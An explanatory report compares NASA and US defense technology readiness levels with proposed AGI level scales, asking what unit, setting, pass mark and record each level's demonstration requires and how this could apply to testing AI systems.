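# Where a technology was tested: readiness levels, AGI levels and the missing test environment

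## What a readiness level and an AGI level are

A technology readiness level (TRL) is a grade from 1 to 9 for how mature a technology is, on a scale that NASA devised. An AGI level is a grade on a newer kind of scale for how far an AI system has come toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI able to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people, though definitions differ. People quote both as a single grade, but the grades rest on different sorts of fact. An engineer arguing for a readiness level might report that "this detector worked in a vacuum chamber under launch vibration", which describes where the detector worked but doesn't compare it with other detectors. A researcher arguing for an AGI level might report that "this model performs at the 90th percentile of skilled adults", which includes a comparison group but leaves out where the model was tested.

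### What each scale is for

Readiness levels help the managers of a space mission or a weapon program decide whether to build a new technology into the design now, spend more on developing it, or drop it. The US Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) defines a readiness assessment as an evaluation of whether a technology is mature enough to include in a larger system. Technologies less mature than recommended have caused program delays and cost increases, according to the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from GAO, the office that audits federal spending for Congress. The scale also lets managers compare different kinds of technology, such as a rocket propellant and a piece of control software. John Mankins's NASA white paper *Technology Readiness Levels* (1995), which describes the nine steps, gives "consistent comparison of maturity between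 different types of technology" as one of the scale's purposes.

NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to the agency's systems engineering handbook, describes a readiness level as, at its most basic, the performance history of a system or component. To assign one, engineers establish what someone demonstrated and under what conditions. They do not have to predict anything or judge whether the design is good, so a component can have a high level and still be the wrong one. The Department of Defense states that the levels do not measure design validity.

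AGI levels began as a response to disagreement over what AGI means. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind compared nine existing definitions in *Position* and found that they differed widely. By one definition, the chatbots of 2023 already qualified because they could discuss almost anything. By another, from OpenAI's charter, AGI has to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Rather than choose one, Morris and colleagues proposed a scale of levels on which each definition has a place, much as the levels of driving automation let people discuss self-driving cars without agreeing on what counts as one. They grade a system on performance, meaning how well it does compared with people, and generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it does that well. The comparison is with adults who have the skill in question, so a model's written English is compared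 with that of literate, fluent speakers, not the whole population.

They offered the ladder as a common language for comparing models, measuring progress and assessing risk, and they hoped it would also give policymakers and regulators clear criteria. Where a model was tested matters more for some of these uses than for others. Two models can be ranked by running both on the same test, since whatever is artificial about the test affects both (though perhaps not equally). A regulator who wants to know what will happen when a hospital or a bank starts using a model is more like the program manager with an untried component, and needs to know where the model was tested as well as its percentile.

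### A bench, a wave tank and the sea

Readiness scales distinguish three kinds of setting, and one machine can pass through all of them. Take a new engine for a lifeboat.

Its makers first bolt it to a workshop bench, feed it clean fuel and let it turn a brake. If it runs, they know that the pump, the cooling and the gearbox work together, but they don't yet know how it will handle salt, cold or waves. The bench is a *laboratory environment*, a controlled setting where testers can learn that the parts work together, but which does not reproduce the conditions of use. The definition in NASA's *Technology Readiness Assessment Best Practices Guide* also covers field tests that take no account of the surroundings the equipment will meet in service, so a test on a calm pond would still be a laboratory test.

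Next the makers mount the engine in a section of hull and put it in a wave tank. They reproduce only the North Sea conditions most likely to stop the engine: a capsize, spray in the air intake, near-freezing water, and a propeller that leaves the water at full throttle. The tank is a *relevant environment*, a test setting that reproduces the most important and most stressing conditions of the intended use. NASA describes it as a "specific subset" of the real conditions that puts stress on whatever is new in the design. In a space example from Mankins, engineers join a solar array made with a new photovoltaic material to power supplies and a supporting structure, then run it in a thermal vacuum chamber under simulated sunlight. The test reproduces the vacuum, temperature and light of the mission but not its other conditions.

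Then the engine goes to sea in a lifeboat, with the boat's own electrics, a crew in wet gloves and whatever weather there is that night. This is the *operational environment*, meaning the real conditions of use, including the surrounding systems, people and demands. It need not be harsher than the tank, which testers can make worse than most nights at sea, but the testers don't choose its conditions, so they may find failures they hadn't thought to check for. The Department of Defense gives this as the reason for operational testing, which is meant to find out whether any "previously unknown or undiscovered design problems" could affect what the equipment has to do.

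NASA points out that an environment relevant to one application may not be relevant to another. If the engine were going into a harbour launch, for example, its tests would not need to include a capsize but would need to include long hours of idling. The intended use is usually clear for an engine, but not for a system whose whole attraction is its generality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-ended domains" for environments with so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way in which people might use a system. An AGI scale that included the phrase "relevant environment" would have to specify which work, and whose, the environment should be relevant to.

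### Terms for the test itself

In this report, a *rung* is one step on any such scale, whether of readiness or of AGI. A rung's *demonstration condition* is the part of its definition that states the setting and evidence required to show that a technology has reached it. NASA's wording for a middle rung, for example, is "validated in relevant environment", where "in relevant environment" is the setting. NASA specifies the required evidence separately, in success criteria listed beside each rung. Nearly all of these require documents, such as a written record of test performance that agrees with the engineers' earlier calculations. If the lifeboat engine survived the wave tank but nobody logged the run, it would not meet the condition.

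The *tested unit* is everything being tested. With the engine, that may include the fuel filter and the mechanic who knows to prime the pump twice. With AI the boundary is easier to get wrong, because people name a model when they mean the model and much of what surrounds it. Bengio and colleagues define a model as a program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation, and a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. They define *scaffolding* as additional software that helps a model with certain tasks, such as a calculator for mathematics. A team can raise a score by improving the scaffolding without changing the model.

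This matters most for agents, AI systems that use tools and work through long tasks. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, lists scaffolding design and the configuration of the sandbox (the sealed-off computing space where the agent works) among the extra considerations in testing agents. In its ARIA test program, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the object under test an "application" and defines it as a system based on generative AI. Human help is also part of the unit being tested. If a tester runs a model five times and keeps the best answer, the score reflects both the model and the tester's judgment.

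A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, run under controlled conditions. It is the nearest thing AI has to a test on a workshop bench, and it is similarly cheap and easy for another team to repeat. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends benchmarks particularly to organizations short of time, expertise or money, but grants that they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". Unlike bench tests of an engine, benchmarks can give scores that are too high because the questions have ended up in the model's training data, a problem Bengio and colleagues call data contamination.

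*Ecological validity* is how closely a test resembles the real tasks and circumstances it is meant to stand for. A test can match the tasks without matching the circumstances. Suppose the engine makers take the throttle log from a real rescue and replay it on the bench. The task is then realistic to the second, but the engine is still running in a dry workshop. Similarly, an AI benchmark built from real office assignments can have unrealistic circumstances if the model receives each assignment complete and neatly worded, with no colleague to ask and no files missing. Morris and colleagues call for ecological validity and define it by the tasks, which should match real ones that people value.

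A test can also resemble real use without putting the system under the same stress. A trial at sea on a calm summer day resembles lifeboat service in almost every respect, but it would not expose the engine to the conditions that make the service hard. A wave tank that reproduces those conditions may be a better test, though it looks nothing like the sea. So a realistic set of tasks is a relevant environment in the engineers' sense only if someone has also worked out which conditions are likely to break the system and included them.

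*Deployment* means release for ordinary use, as distinct from a supervised trial under real conditions. Bengio and colleagues similarly define it as putting an AI system into operational use and making it available to users in real-world settings. A technology can be tested in its operational environment without being deployed, though people often treat the two as one idea. For example, a lifeboat station can take the new engine out on real calls while the old boat sails alongside, ready to take over. NASA describes a similar practice for ground launch equipment, which engineers sometimes run in "shadow mode", in parallel with the current operation, before anything depends on it.

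A company can release a chatbot to millions of people and still have no good record of how well they do with it. Wide use exposes the system to real conditions, but it produces evidence only if somebody measures the results. NIST (2026) says measurement has to continue after deployment, partly to confirm that a system works reliably and as expected in real-world use, and partly to catch unforeseen outputs and drift.

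The distinction matters for AGI scales because Morris and colleagues deliberately kept deployment out of their definition of AGI. That choice rules out a level that a system reaches only by being on sale or replacing workers, but not obviously one that it reaches only through a supervised trial in a real workplace.

### Four questions for any claimed level

The question, then, is whether any scale of progress toward AGI has a demonstration condition comparable to the ones on the readiness scale, and what such a condition could be if none does. The same four things need asking of every scale and every body of test evidence that bears on it:

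1. What unit did the testers test?
2. In what setting?
3. Against what pass mark?
4. With what record?

They adapt NASA's procedure. NASA's assessors determine a readiness level by asking what units a project has built, at what scale, and in what environment it has tested them. The pass mark and the record are in the success criteria.

One of NASA's illustrations gives all four answers, so someone who disputes the level can identify which answer they disagree with. A planned camera for observing from orbit includes a three-metre telescope, and its sharpness depends on the distance between two mirrors. The unit is a full-scale prototype of the mirrors and the structure that holds them. The setting is a test that includes launch vibration and distortion from temperature changes. The pass mark is a distance that stays stable to within a fraction of a micrometre. The record is a document in which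 the engineers compare the measured performance with their predictions.

The sentence about the model at the 90th percentile of skilled adults gives the pass mark but only part of the unit. It names "this model" without listing any tools, instructions or human help. It also leaves out the setting and the record. But the sentence is only a summary, and the definition of the level behind it might supply what is missing, as the definitions of the readiness levels do when an engineer reports only "TRL 6".

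## NASA's scale: the test environment named at each rung

If an engineer reports only "TRL 6", readers have to infer the test environment from NASA's definition of that level. NASA took about forty years to reach its present definitions and changed its wording for the test environment several times in the process.

### From seven levels to nine

Technology readiness levels grew out of the flight readiness review, in which engineers check that a vehicle is fit to fly. *From NASA to EU*, Mihály Héder's 2017 history of the scale, dates the next step to 1969, when NASA was planning for the years after Apollo and planners suggested a technology readiness review to check whether the technology to build a space station was ready. Stan Sadin of NASA Headquarters turned the idea into a graded scale in 1974. *From NASA to Startups*, a Lab to Market Leadership podcast interview with Mankins, credits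 Sadin with joining "technology readiness" to "levels".

Sadin and two colleagues published the levels in 1989 to help NASA move new technology from research into missions. Apollo and the planetary missions had left the agency with a large stock of new technology, but research teams too often failed to hand new concepts on to the missions that could have used them. NASA's managers compared successful and failed handoffs and found that the successful research projects had carried their technology almost to flight readiness. The levels gave research and mission teams a common way to describe how far along a technology was.

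The early version of NASA's scale had seven levels. The first three covered basic principles, a possible application and a proof of concept. Level 4 required a component to work in the laboratory, and level 5 required it to work in a "simulated or real-space environment". Level 6 required a whole system to work in a simulated environment, and level 7 required it to work in space.

NASA did not expect every technology to reach the top level. A mission could use electronic circuits at level 5, after ground tests in a simulated environment, but a propulsion system needed at least level 6 and preferably level 7. Héder points out that the need to test technologies in space also gave NASA an argument for a space station, where engineers could run those tests.

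Mankins added levels 8 and 9, for the finished system, in the late 1980s, and NASA was planning with all nine by 1991. The 1995 white paper gave each level an example and a typical cost, and used "relevant" at levels 5 and 6, where the scale had previously used "simulated". The new term covers more than test chambers. Mankins describes a lightweight radiator that uses liquid droplets to shed heat. Whether it works depends on weightlessness, vacuum and temperature acting together, so its relevant environment is space, and engineers would have to fly a small working model to reach TRL 6. Mankins puts the cost of TRL 6 at a fraction of the cost of TRL 7 if the test can be done on the ground, and at nearly the same if it can't.

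### The nine rungs today

The current definitions are in an appendix to NPR 7123.1, the systems engineering rules that NASA (2023) makes mandatory for its employees. Each rung has a one-line definition, separate descriptions for hardware and software, and success criteria, which some NASA documents call exit criteria. The table condenses all of this. A breadboard is a rough assembly that shows a design can function, and a brassboard is closer to the eventual product.

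| TRL | Setting | Hardware | Software | Success criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Nothing to test yet: scientific knowledge behind a concept | Knowledge of the architecture and the mathematics | Peer-reviewed documentation of the underlying research |
| 2 | None | Nothing to test yet: a practical but speculative application | Basic principles in code, with synthetic data | Written description covering feasibility and benefit |
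| 3 | None in the definition; laboratory studies in the description | Proof of concept for the critical function | Separate components with limited functions | Documented results that validate predictions of key parameters |
| 4 | Laboratory | Low-fidelity breadboard | Key components, joined together | Documented performance in agreement with predictions; written definition of the potentially relevant environment |
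| 5 | Relevant | Medium-fidelity component or brassboard with realistic supporting parts | End-to-end software, connected to existing systems or to simulations of the target environment | Documented performance in agreement with predictions; written scaling requirements; predictions for later phases |
| 6 | Relevant | High-fidelity prototype of a system or subsystem that deals with all critical scaling issues | Prototype on full-scale, realistic problems, partly integrated with existing systems | Documented performance in agreement with predictions |
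| 7 | Operational | High-fidelity prototype or engineering unit on the actual platform | Prototype with all key functions, well integrated with operational systems | Documented performance in agreement with predictions |
| 8 | Test and analysis *for* the operational environment | Final product in its final configuration | Finished, debugged software in simulated operational scenarios | Documented performance that verifies predictions |
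| 9 | Actual mission | Final product | Finished software with continuing support | Documented results of the mission |

NASA first specifies a test environment in its definition of TRL 4. The evidence for the three levels below is, respectively, a published principle, a written concept and a proof of concept. One of NASA's examples for TRL 3 includes a heat test on solar cell samples. But the engineers are only trying to show that the critical function, in that case a better way of welding the cells, is possible, and NASA doesn't specify where they should test it.

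From TRL 4 upward, NASA has six rungs but only three kinds of environment, so the environment alone can't distinguish every rung. TRL 5 and TRL 6 both require a relevant environment but differ in what engineers test there, as two of NASA's telescope examples show. In the TRL 5 example, a planned six-metre telescope made of several petals, engineers made one-metre mirrors from different materials, tested them at 30 kelvin (about -243°C), picked a material and extrapolated to the full size. In the TRL 6 example, the orbiting camera with the two mirrors a fixed distance apart, they built the mirrors and their supporting structure at full scale before the test.

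NASA counts the test of a 100-kilowatt plasma engine in a vacuum chamber as a laboratory test, at TRL 4, although the engine is meant for a vacuum. The engine ran for ten hours in total, at most three minutes at a time. NASA doesn't explain the grade, but presumably such short runs leave out much of what would strain the engine in flight.

Near the top of the scale, a higher level can have a less realistic test setting. A prototype reaches TRL 7 by working in the operational environment, as the Mars Pathfinder rover did on Mars. The final product can reach TRL 8 on the ground. NASA's examples are the Cassini and Galileo spacecraft after qualification but before launch. TRL 8 is higher because the item is now the finished product. Mankins adds that NASA has not always done TRL 7 demonstrations and would normally reserve them for critical, fairly risky technologies, though every technology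 in an actual system goes through TRL 8. So a spacecraft part can go from a test chamber to its first mission without a prototype having flown.

To meet the success criteria for TRL 4 to TRL 7, an item has to perform as its engineers predicted before the test, so there is no fixed pass mark. On a strict reading, a component that did far better than predicted would also fail, because its engineers evidently did not understand it.

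TRL 4's second criterion requires engineers to define the relevant environment in writing before anyone tests the item in it. The software description adds that they predict how the item will perform there. In one of NASA's examples, a team fires a rough version of a rocket engine at ordinary air pressure, then calculates the thrust it should give at the pressure and temperature of its intended use. Defining the environment first makes cheating harder, because a team that defined it after the tests could leave out whichever condition had broken the engine. Similarly, engineers document the scaling requirements at TRL 5 before they build the larger prototype for TRL 6.

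The software column matters most for comparison with AI, because heat and vibration do not wear out a program. A realistic software test depends instead on the data, the size of the problem and the other systems the program works with. NASA's descriptions begin with synthetic data at TRL 2, move to simulations of the target environment at TRL 5 and "full-scale, realistic problems" at TRL 6, and reach operational hardware and software at TRL 7. Coding tasks taken from real projects and run in an isolated computing environment might supply the realistic problems of TRL 6, but not the partial integration with existing systems that NASA also describes at that level. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a web page from its Earth science technology office preserved in a 2017 copy, says that information systems need more precise categories than these.

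### "Relevant" or "operational" at TRL 6

The current version of that page, NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, defines TRL 6 as a demonstration "in an operational environment", but the hardware description beside it has the prototype operating "in a relevant environment". NPR 7123.1 has "relevant" in both places.

The history of NPR 7123.1 probably explains the slip. The change log of an earlier edition (NASA, 2013) shows that NASA replaced its table of levels in March 2014 with one from another set of rules, NPR 7120.8. In late May it changed "operational" to "relevant" in the definition of TRL 6. The Earth science page looks like a copy of the table from before the correction. Its last column is headed "Exit Criteria", as in the NPR 7120.8 table in the National Academies' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels*, whereas NPR 7123.1 now has "Success criteria". NPR 7123.1 prevails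 when NASA's directives conflict over the levels, so "relevant" is the correct word.

If TRL 6 required testing in the operational environment rather than a relevant one, it would differ from TRL 7 only in how finished the prototype was, and nobody could bring a spacecraft part to TRL 6 without launching it. The full-scale camera mirrors would no longer qualify, and neither would another of NASA's examples, a test of the air loop for the Orion capsule's spacesuits in which people wore the suits in a vacuum chamber. The US defense department also distinguishes between the two environments, and the law on major weapon programs depends on the word "relevant".

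Money is the other reason this matters. Héder reports that a chief scientist at Boeing, reviewing the company's use of the scale in 2008, found that most projects reached TRL 6 before committing even 10% of their total funds. TRL 6 is therefore about the last point at which managers can drop a technology cheaply. If reaching it required a launch, they would have to spend much of the money before they had the evidence to decide.

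### A new detector in a proven telescope

NASA's December 2024 guide to demonstrating TRL 6 gives the example of a project that wants to put a new detector into a proven telescope. We can work through this example using the definitions in NPR 7123.1.

The engineers first identify the unproven part, which is the detector, since only the telescope has a performance history. NASA's systems engineering handbook assigns a system the level of its least mature part, so the instrument's level can be no higher than the detector's.

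Suppose the detector team has built a smaller prototype that works well in the laboratory. This does not count as TRL 6, because the laboratory leaves out the conditions of launch and flight, and the prototype is too small to show problems that arise only at full size. A larger detector may give off more heat, for instance, or bend more when the rocket shakes. A smaller prototype can still qualify. Mankins's droplet radiator was to fly as a sub-scale model that engineers could scale up, and NASA asks for a prototype that "adequately addresses all critical scaling issues". The team would have to show that nothing important changes between the prototype and the full-size detector.

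So the team builds a high-fidelity prototype, and then has to give it a relevant environment. For this detector that means four kinds of test:

- vibration, to reproduce the launch;
- thermal vacuum, in a chamber with no air to carry heat away and with the temperatures of the mission;
- radiation, which can damage a detector's sensitive material and add noise to its images;
- electromagnetic tests, to find out whether the detector and the electronics around it disturb one another.

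The view from orbit could not make the detector fail, so the tests can leave it out.

Finally, the engineers compare the results with their predictions and document the comparison. If they predicted that a given dose of radiation would raise the noise by a tenth, and it does, the result supports their understanding of the detector. If the noise rises by half, they need to explain why, even if the images still look usable.

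None of these tests requires a launch, which is why TRL 6 is affordable for a detector. But a mission can impose several of these conditions at once, while engineers may test them one at a time, so they could miss a fault that appears only when conditions combine. This is why the droplet radiator has to be tested in space, and it is also a reason to do a TRL 7 demonstration of a riskier technology.

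### Proven parts in a new use

The telescope keeps its high level only while its surroundings stay much the same. NASA calls such proven items "heritage" systems. Under its handbook, a heritage item drops from TRL 9 to TRL 5, at least at first, if the architecture around it and the environment have changed. Further analysis may show that the new conditions are close enough to the old ones to justify TRL 6 or TRL 7.

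A battery that has run for years on satellites around the Earth might start at TRL 5 for a Mars lander, one rung below a new detector that has only been through the test chambers, because the battery ran in a different environment. In 1995 Mankins applied similar reasoning to improvements, so a new engine for a launch vehicle already in service would start again at the appropriate lower level. NASA warns that projects often underestimate the work of adapting heritage systems and so skimp on key development steps.

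Under NASA's handbook, a unit gets a lower level than its parts if those parts have never worked together, even if the parts themselves are unchanged. Engineers judge how much lower from the complexity of the integration. Héder cites the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft whose technologies were each at a high level. The combination failed because some components used metric units and others imperial ones.

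A readiness level therefore belongs to a technology in a particular use, and one technology can have several levels at once, as Héder observes. By this rule, a language model with hundreds of uses would have a level for each use, and some of those levels would be low.

### What the European Union kept

The scale first reached Europe through the space industry, with most of its detail intact. The European Space Agency adopted it in the mid-2000s with a handbook that closely followed NASA's definitions, and in 2013 the International Organization for Standardization published a standard for space systems with three examples for each level. The European Union then brought the scale into general research policy through its Horizon 2020 funding program, which used the levels to set the start and end points of projects in fields as different as nanotechnology and energy. Héder argues that the scale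 became less concrete as it spread, and comparing NASA's definitions with those in the European Commission's *Technology readiness levels (TRL)* shows where.

| TRL | NASA | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Component and/or breadboard validation in a laboratory environment | Technology validated in lab |
| 5 | Component and/or brassboard validated in a relevant environment | Technology validated in relevant environment |
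| 6 | System/sub-system model or prototype demonstration in a relevant environment | Technology demonstrated in relevant environment |
| 7 | System prototype demonstration in an operational environment | Same wording as NASA's |
| 8 | Finished system that tests and demonstrations have qualified for flight | System complete and qualified |
| 9 | Finished system that has proved itself on successful missions | Actual system proven in operational environment |

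The EU scale kept NASA's names for the environments almost unchanged, but not its descriptions of the unit being tested. From TRL 4 to TRL 6, the EU refers only to "technology", where NASA specifies a component, then a better component, then a prototype of a system. The EU wording for TRL 5 and TRL 6 differs only in "validated" versus "demonstrated", and a researcher with a single promising component could plausibly claim either. For a group of industrial fields that the EU calls key enabling technologies, the Commission adds that the environment should be "industrially relevant", which is no more precise.

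The EU also left out the assessment process that NASA and the US defense department used with the scale. Both agencies developed guidelines for assessing a level and brought in assessors from outside the team building the technology. Héder found no such guidelines in most of the fields that Horizon 2020 covered, and argues that without set criteria there is no indisputable way to establish a level. In EU projects the level is "self-declared" and may differ from sector to sector, according to EURAXESS, the Commission's website for researchers. Grant applicants therefore rate the readiness of the projects they want funded. An AGI scale that borrowed only the phrase "relevant environment" would have the same problem.

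Héder predicted that this would lead to confusion and abuse in the pursuit of funding, but admits there was no data to support the prediction, because hardly any of the projects had finished by 2017. The loss of detail is easier to establish, and others had noticed it. *The TRL Scale as a R&I Policy Tool*, a 2014 paper from EARTO, the association of Europe's research and technology organisations, had argued that the scale needed adapting before it could be used for EU funding decisions. Héder also acknowledges that adoption was uneven. The energy chapter of the EU's program covered how to assess projects from TRL 7 up, and the health chapter did not use the levels at all.

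Even if the EU restored every missing definition, Héder's last difficulty would remain, which is that environments can change. Space hardly does, so a part proven there stays proven for the same use, but the environment in which software runs changes a great deal. SHA-1, a method of computing a short fingerprint that lets a computer check whether anyone has altered a message, was once safe and widely used, which would have put it at TRL 9. Computing then became so cheap that by 2015 an attacker could have forged a matching fingerprint for around $100,000 of rented computer time. The scale has no level for a technology that used to work but no longer does because its environment changed. Héder concludes that for information technology a bare "TRL 8" is virtually meaningless, and that a useful statement must give at least the level, the environment and the date.

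## The US defense version: how "relevant environment" is defined and what the law asks

In 1999 GAO concluded that weapon programs took on more risk when they relied on immature technology, and it recommended wider use of NASA's readiness levels. The US Department of Defense formally endorsed the scale in 2001. The department kept the nine levels but buys a different kind of equipment. A spacecraft part usually has one mission, and its engineers can list in advance the conditions it will face. One military display might be used by a vehicle crew, a helicopter pilot and a soldier on foot, and a test with the pilot may reveal little about how well it will work for the soldier. So the department had to decide how much of a technology's intended use a test must represent.

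It did so in the June 2023 edition of its guidebook on readiness assessments. Another edition followed in February 2025. MITRE's *The Transition Maturity Framework (TMaF) Quick Start Guide* (2026) links to that later edition and lists TRL 5 to 7 with practically the same one-line definitions.

Assessors grade each "critical technology element" of a ship or missile rather than the whole system. The Department of Defense defines such an element as something that the system depends on to meet its operational requirements and that is new, used in a new way, or in an area of major technical risk. A tank with a proven engine and experimental armor would need a readiness level for the armor.

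### What each environment is for

The department defines a relevant environment as a set of stressing conditions that testers apply to a technology to find out whether its design has to change. The conditions must be "representative of the full spectrum of intended operational employments", meaning all the ways forces are meant to use the equipment. At TRL 5 the technology is tested as part of a component, and at TRL 6 as part of a system or subsystem.

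This definition goes further than NASA's in two ways. NASA asks for the conditions that put stress on whatever is new in the design and leaves the range of uses to the project, while the department asks for conditions that represent every intended use. The department also ties the test to the "threshold" functions, the minimum the program requires, so the pass mark doesn't depend on what the technology's engineers predicted. Assessors still ask how the results compared with expectations.

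An operational environment is also a set of conditions representative of the full spectrum of uses, but it serves a different purpose. Testers put a prototype (TRL 7) or the actual system (TRL 8) into it to find out whether previously unknown design problems could affect the required functions. The definition omits the word "stressing", which makes sense because engineers need some idea of what might fail before they can choose a stressing condition. To find faults they haven't thought of, they have to test the technology in its real surroundings.

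Neither "relevant environment" nor "operational environment" refers to a kind of place. For TRL 6, the department accepts a "high-fidelity laboratory environment", where the equipment can simulate all of a system's specifications, so a test inside a laboratory building can count as a test in a relevant environment. Its example of an operational environment is a vehicle or aircraft, with the new technology installed, on a test bed or test range. A range has real terrain and weather but no enemy, so a TRL 7 demonstration can still leave out an important part of war.

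### Covering every intended use

For both relevant and operational environments, the department accepts two ways to show that a technology works across its intended uses. A program can test it across the full range of those uses, or test the important ones and extend the result to the others with "accepted" analytical techniques.

Aircraft show why the department allows analysis. Nobody can fly every combination of speed, altitude and load, so programs test scale models in several wind tunnels to get data on different flight conditions, add computer simulations of the airflow, and confirm the results with flight tests. Engineers trust the calculations between the tested points because aerodynamic theory has a long record of accurate predictions.

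How much testing a program can replace with analysis depends on how well engineers already understand that type of design. For an ordinary new ship's hull, the department usually relies on analysis, simulation, scale models in a towing tank and tests of subsystems on land. For a hull that departs a long way from existing knowledge, programs usually need a full-scale prototype, even though one is slow and expensive to build. Similarly, assessors may look for tests with free-flying models when an aircraft's shape differs significantly from existing ones.

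A few successful demonstrations don't meet either standard. The department rules out relying on "one or a few demonstrations under only the most favorable conditions" or on tests in a few useful environments. It asks for "a body of data or accepted theory" that supports confidence across the whole range. A few successes can be luck, since a device that fails 45% of the time still has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing five independent trials in a row. More trials under the same conditions reduce that risk, but even a thousand trials on a dry, sunny test range provide no data on rain.

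One of the department's examples shows how hard it is to judge coverage. Engineers developed a display that projects images onto the retina so that infantry soldiers could view computer images where a laptop would be impractical. The soldiers' environment may include combat, harsh weather and long distances on foot. The military tested early prototypes with commanders of Stryker armored vehicles and with helicopter pilots, and the department rates the technology TRL 6 based on those tests. It says TRL 7 would require testing the display in the infantry soldier's operational environment.

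The vehicle and the cockpit were real settings, but for other users. The department's definition of a relevant environment seems to require an explanation of how a test in either one represents rain or a long march, but the department doesn't give one. TRL 6 looks high unless some analysis provides that explanation.

Coverage also makes the definitions awkward to apply to AI. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on narrow military systems such as image classifiers, warns that a model might reach TRL 7 and still fail on inputs outside its training distribution, the range of data it learned from. If those inputs are part of the intended use, a strict assessor who noticed the omission could reply that the model had not reached TRL 7, because its tests did not represent the full spectrum. Testing every input is impossible, and engineers have no theory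 of neural networks as well accepted as aerodynamics that would let them predict performance on untested inputs from test results.

### What an assessor has to ask

Beside each hardware level the department lists the evidence that should support it. For TRL 5 to 7 this includes questions.

| Question | TRL 5 | TRL 6 | TRL 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did the test setting differ from the operational environment? | Yes | Yes | No |
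| How did the results compare with expectations? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What problems came up? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the team refine the breadboard to match the eventual system more closely? | Yes | No | No |
| Who performed the tests? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What will the team do about the problems before the next level? | No | Yes | Yes |

The question about the setting is the most useful one for the comparison with AGI scales. It requires someone to write down how the test differed from real use, so that a reader can judge whether the differences matter. The test doesn't have to match real use, and no relevant environment does. For NASA's telescope detector, one difference would be that the engineers tested the conditions one at a time.

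The department stops asking this question at TRL 7, presumably because the test is then supposed to take place in the operational environment. Since a test range counts as an operational environment, the question would be worth asking at TRL 7 too.

The department's advice on missiles shows how one difference between a test and real use can affect the readiness level the test supports. Engineers can put a prototype of the sensor that guides a missile to its target on a tower overlooking a tactical target. If the tower gives the right viewpoint and range, and motion doesn't matter, the test may support TRL 5. If motion does matter, they may have to use captive carry, which means carrying the sensor through the air on an aircraft or missile without launching it as a weapon. Motion almost always matters to guidance, so captive carry is the norm for TRL 5, and a demonstration on a prototype or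 stand-in missile is the norm for TRL 6. The tower test is enough for TRL 5 only if the assessor judges that the missing motion could not have made the sensor fail.

Other missile parts face different obstacles. The department assigns TRL 4 to components tested in hardware-in-the-loop simulations, where real parts respond to a simulated flight. A fuze can reach TRL 6 only through a flight test, because the test has to include the function that keeps the weapon safe and then arms it. The explosive payload often needs both a sled test, to see whether it penetrates, and an arena test, to see how it fragments.

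The department appears stricter than NASA on space hardware, though their positions may be compatible. It states that environmental qualification tests, such as exposure to vacuum, extreme temperatures and solar radiation, are not the same as the demonstration in a relevant environment that TRL 6 requires. NASA's detector reaches TRL 6 through similar tests. However, qualification often means checking that hardware survives a fixed list of conditions, whereas NASA's engineers measure how well the detector performs under them and compare the results with their predictions. The department gives no reason for its rule, so this is only a likely reading. Under it, a detector that came out of the test chamber undamaged, but that nobody had operated inside, would not meet the TRL 6 requirement.

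### Hardware and software

The department has separate definitions for software, and they change in a different order as the levels rise.

| TRL | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Component or breadboard in a laboratory | Module or subsystem in a laboratory, meaning the environment in which programmers develop the prototype |
| 5 | Component or breadboard in a relevant environment | Module or subsystem in a relevant environment |
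| 6 | Model or prototype of a system or subsystem in a relevant environment | Module or subsystem in a relevant end-to-end environment |
| 7 | System prototype in an operational environment | System prototype in an operational, high-fidelity environment |
| 8 | Finished system, qualified through test and demonstration | Finished system, qualified through test and demonstration in an operational environment |

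To move from TRL 5 to TRL 6, hardware engineers test a more complete unit in the same kind of environment. Software engineers can test the same module or subsystem in a wider, end-to-end environment. The software version suits AI better, because a laboratory test and a workplace trial may use the same model and differ in how much of the real work surrounds it.

The evidence the department asks for at each software level is more specific than the level's definition. For TRL 4, it accepts a stand-alone prototype that solves a synthetic problem at full scale, or one that processes "fully representative data sets". By that standard, a language model that does well on a benchmark of real office documents has only laboratory evidence, however representative the documents are, because it reads them outside any office's systems.

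For TRL 5, a claim of readiness in a relevant environment needs a detailed architecture that exposes every component affecting the critical software. This requirement applies to the tested unit, and it could be hard to meet with a commercial AI model because a company that uses one over the internet may not know which version it is using on a given day.

At TRL 6, the department asks for the same realistic problems and partial integration as NASA. The software entries don't contain the list of questions that accompanies the hardware levels, but the TRL 6 evidence includes the same idea by requiring that comparisons between the tested and operational environments be "analytically understood". The team should also have begun to analyze how people will use the software.

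For TRL 7, the software has to perform acceptably under what the department calls operational factors, which include heavy system load, user interaction, security, and communications with realistic limits on speed and delay. The department also includes "cyber-congested" and "cyber-contested" conditions in the progression through relevant and operational environments, so the setting can include a crowded or hostile network.

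### "Perhaps the most difficult characteristic to interpret"

The department still describes environment as "perhaps the most difficult characteristic to interpret". Evaluators assign a level by matching the evidence to a definition, but the department says the definitions often don't account for every situation. When a technology's record doesn't fit the literal wording, evaluators have to judge whether what it achieved is equivalent.

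The department repeats a warning from GAO's 2020 guide that organizations can easily use "simulated environment", "relevant environment" and "operational environment" to mean different things. A contractor and a program office could therefore agree that a sensor has passed in a relevant environment while having different tests in mind.

The department notes that readiness assessments may not address reliability, safety, or how well people can work with the system. MITRE's framework therefore puts the readiness levels beside separate scales for manufacturing, funding commitments, formal requirements and the willingness of troops to adopt the equipment. MITRE attaches the motto "Demo-able ≠ Deployable" to the readiness levels, which restates the distinction between a supervised trial and deployment.

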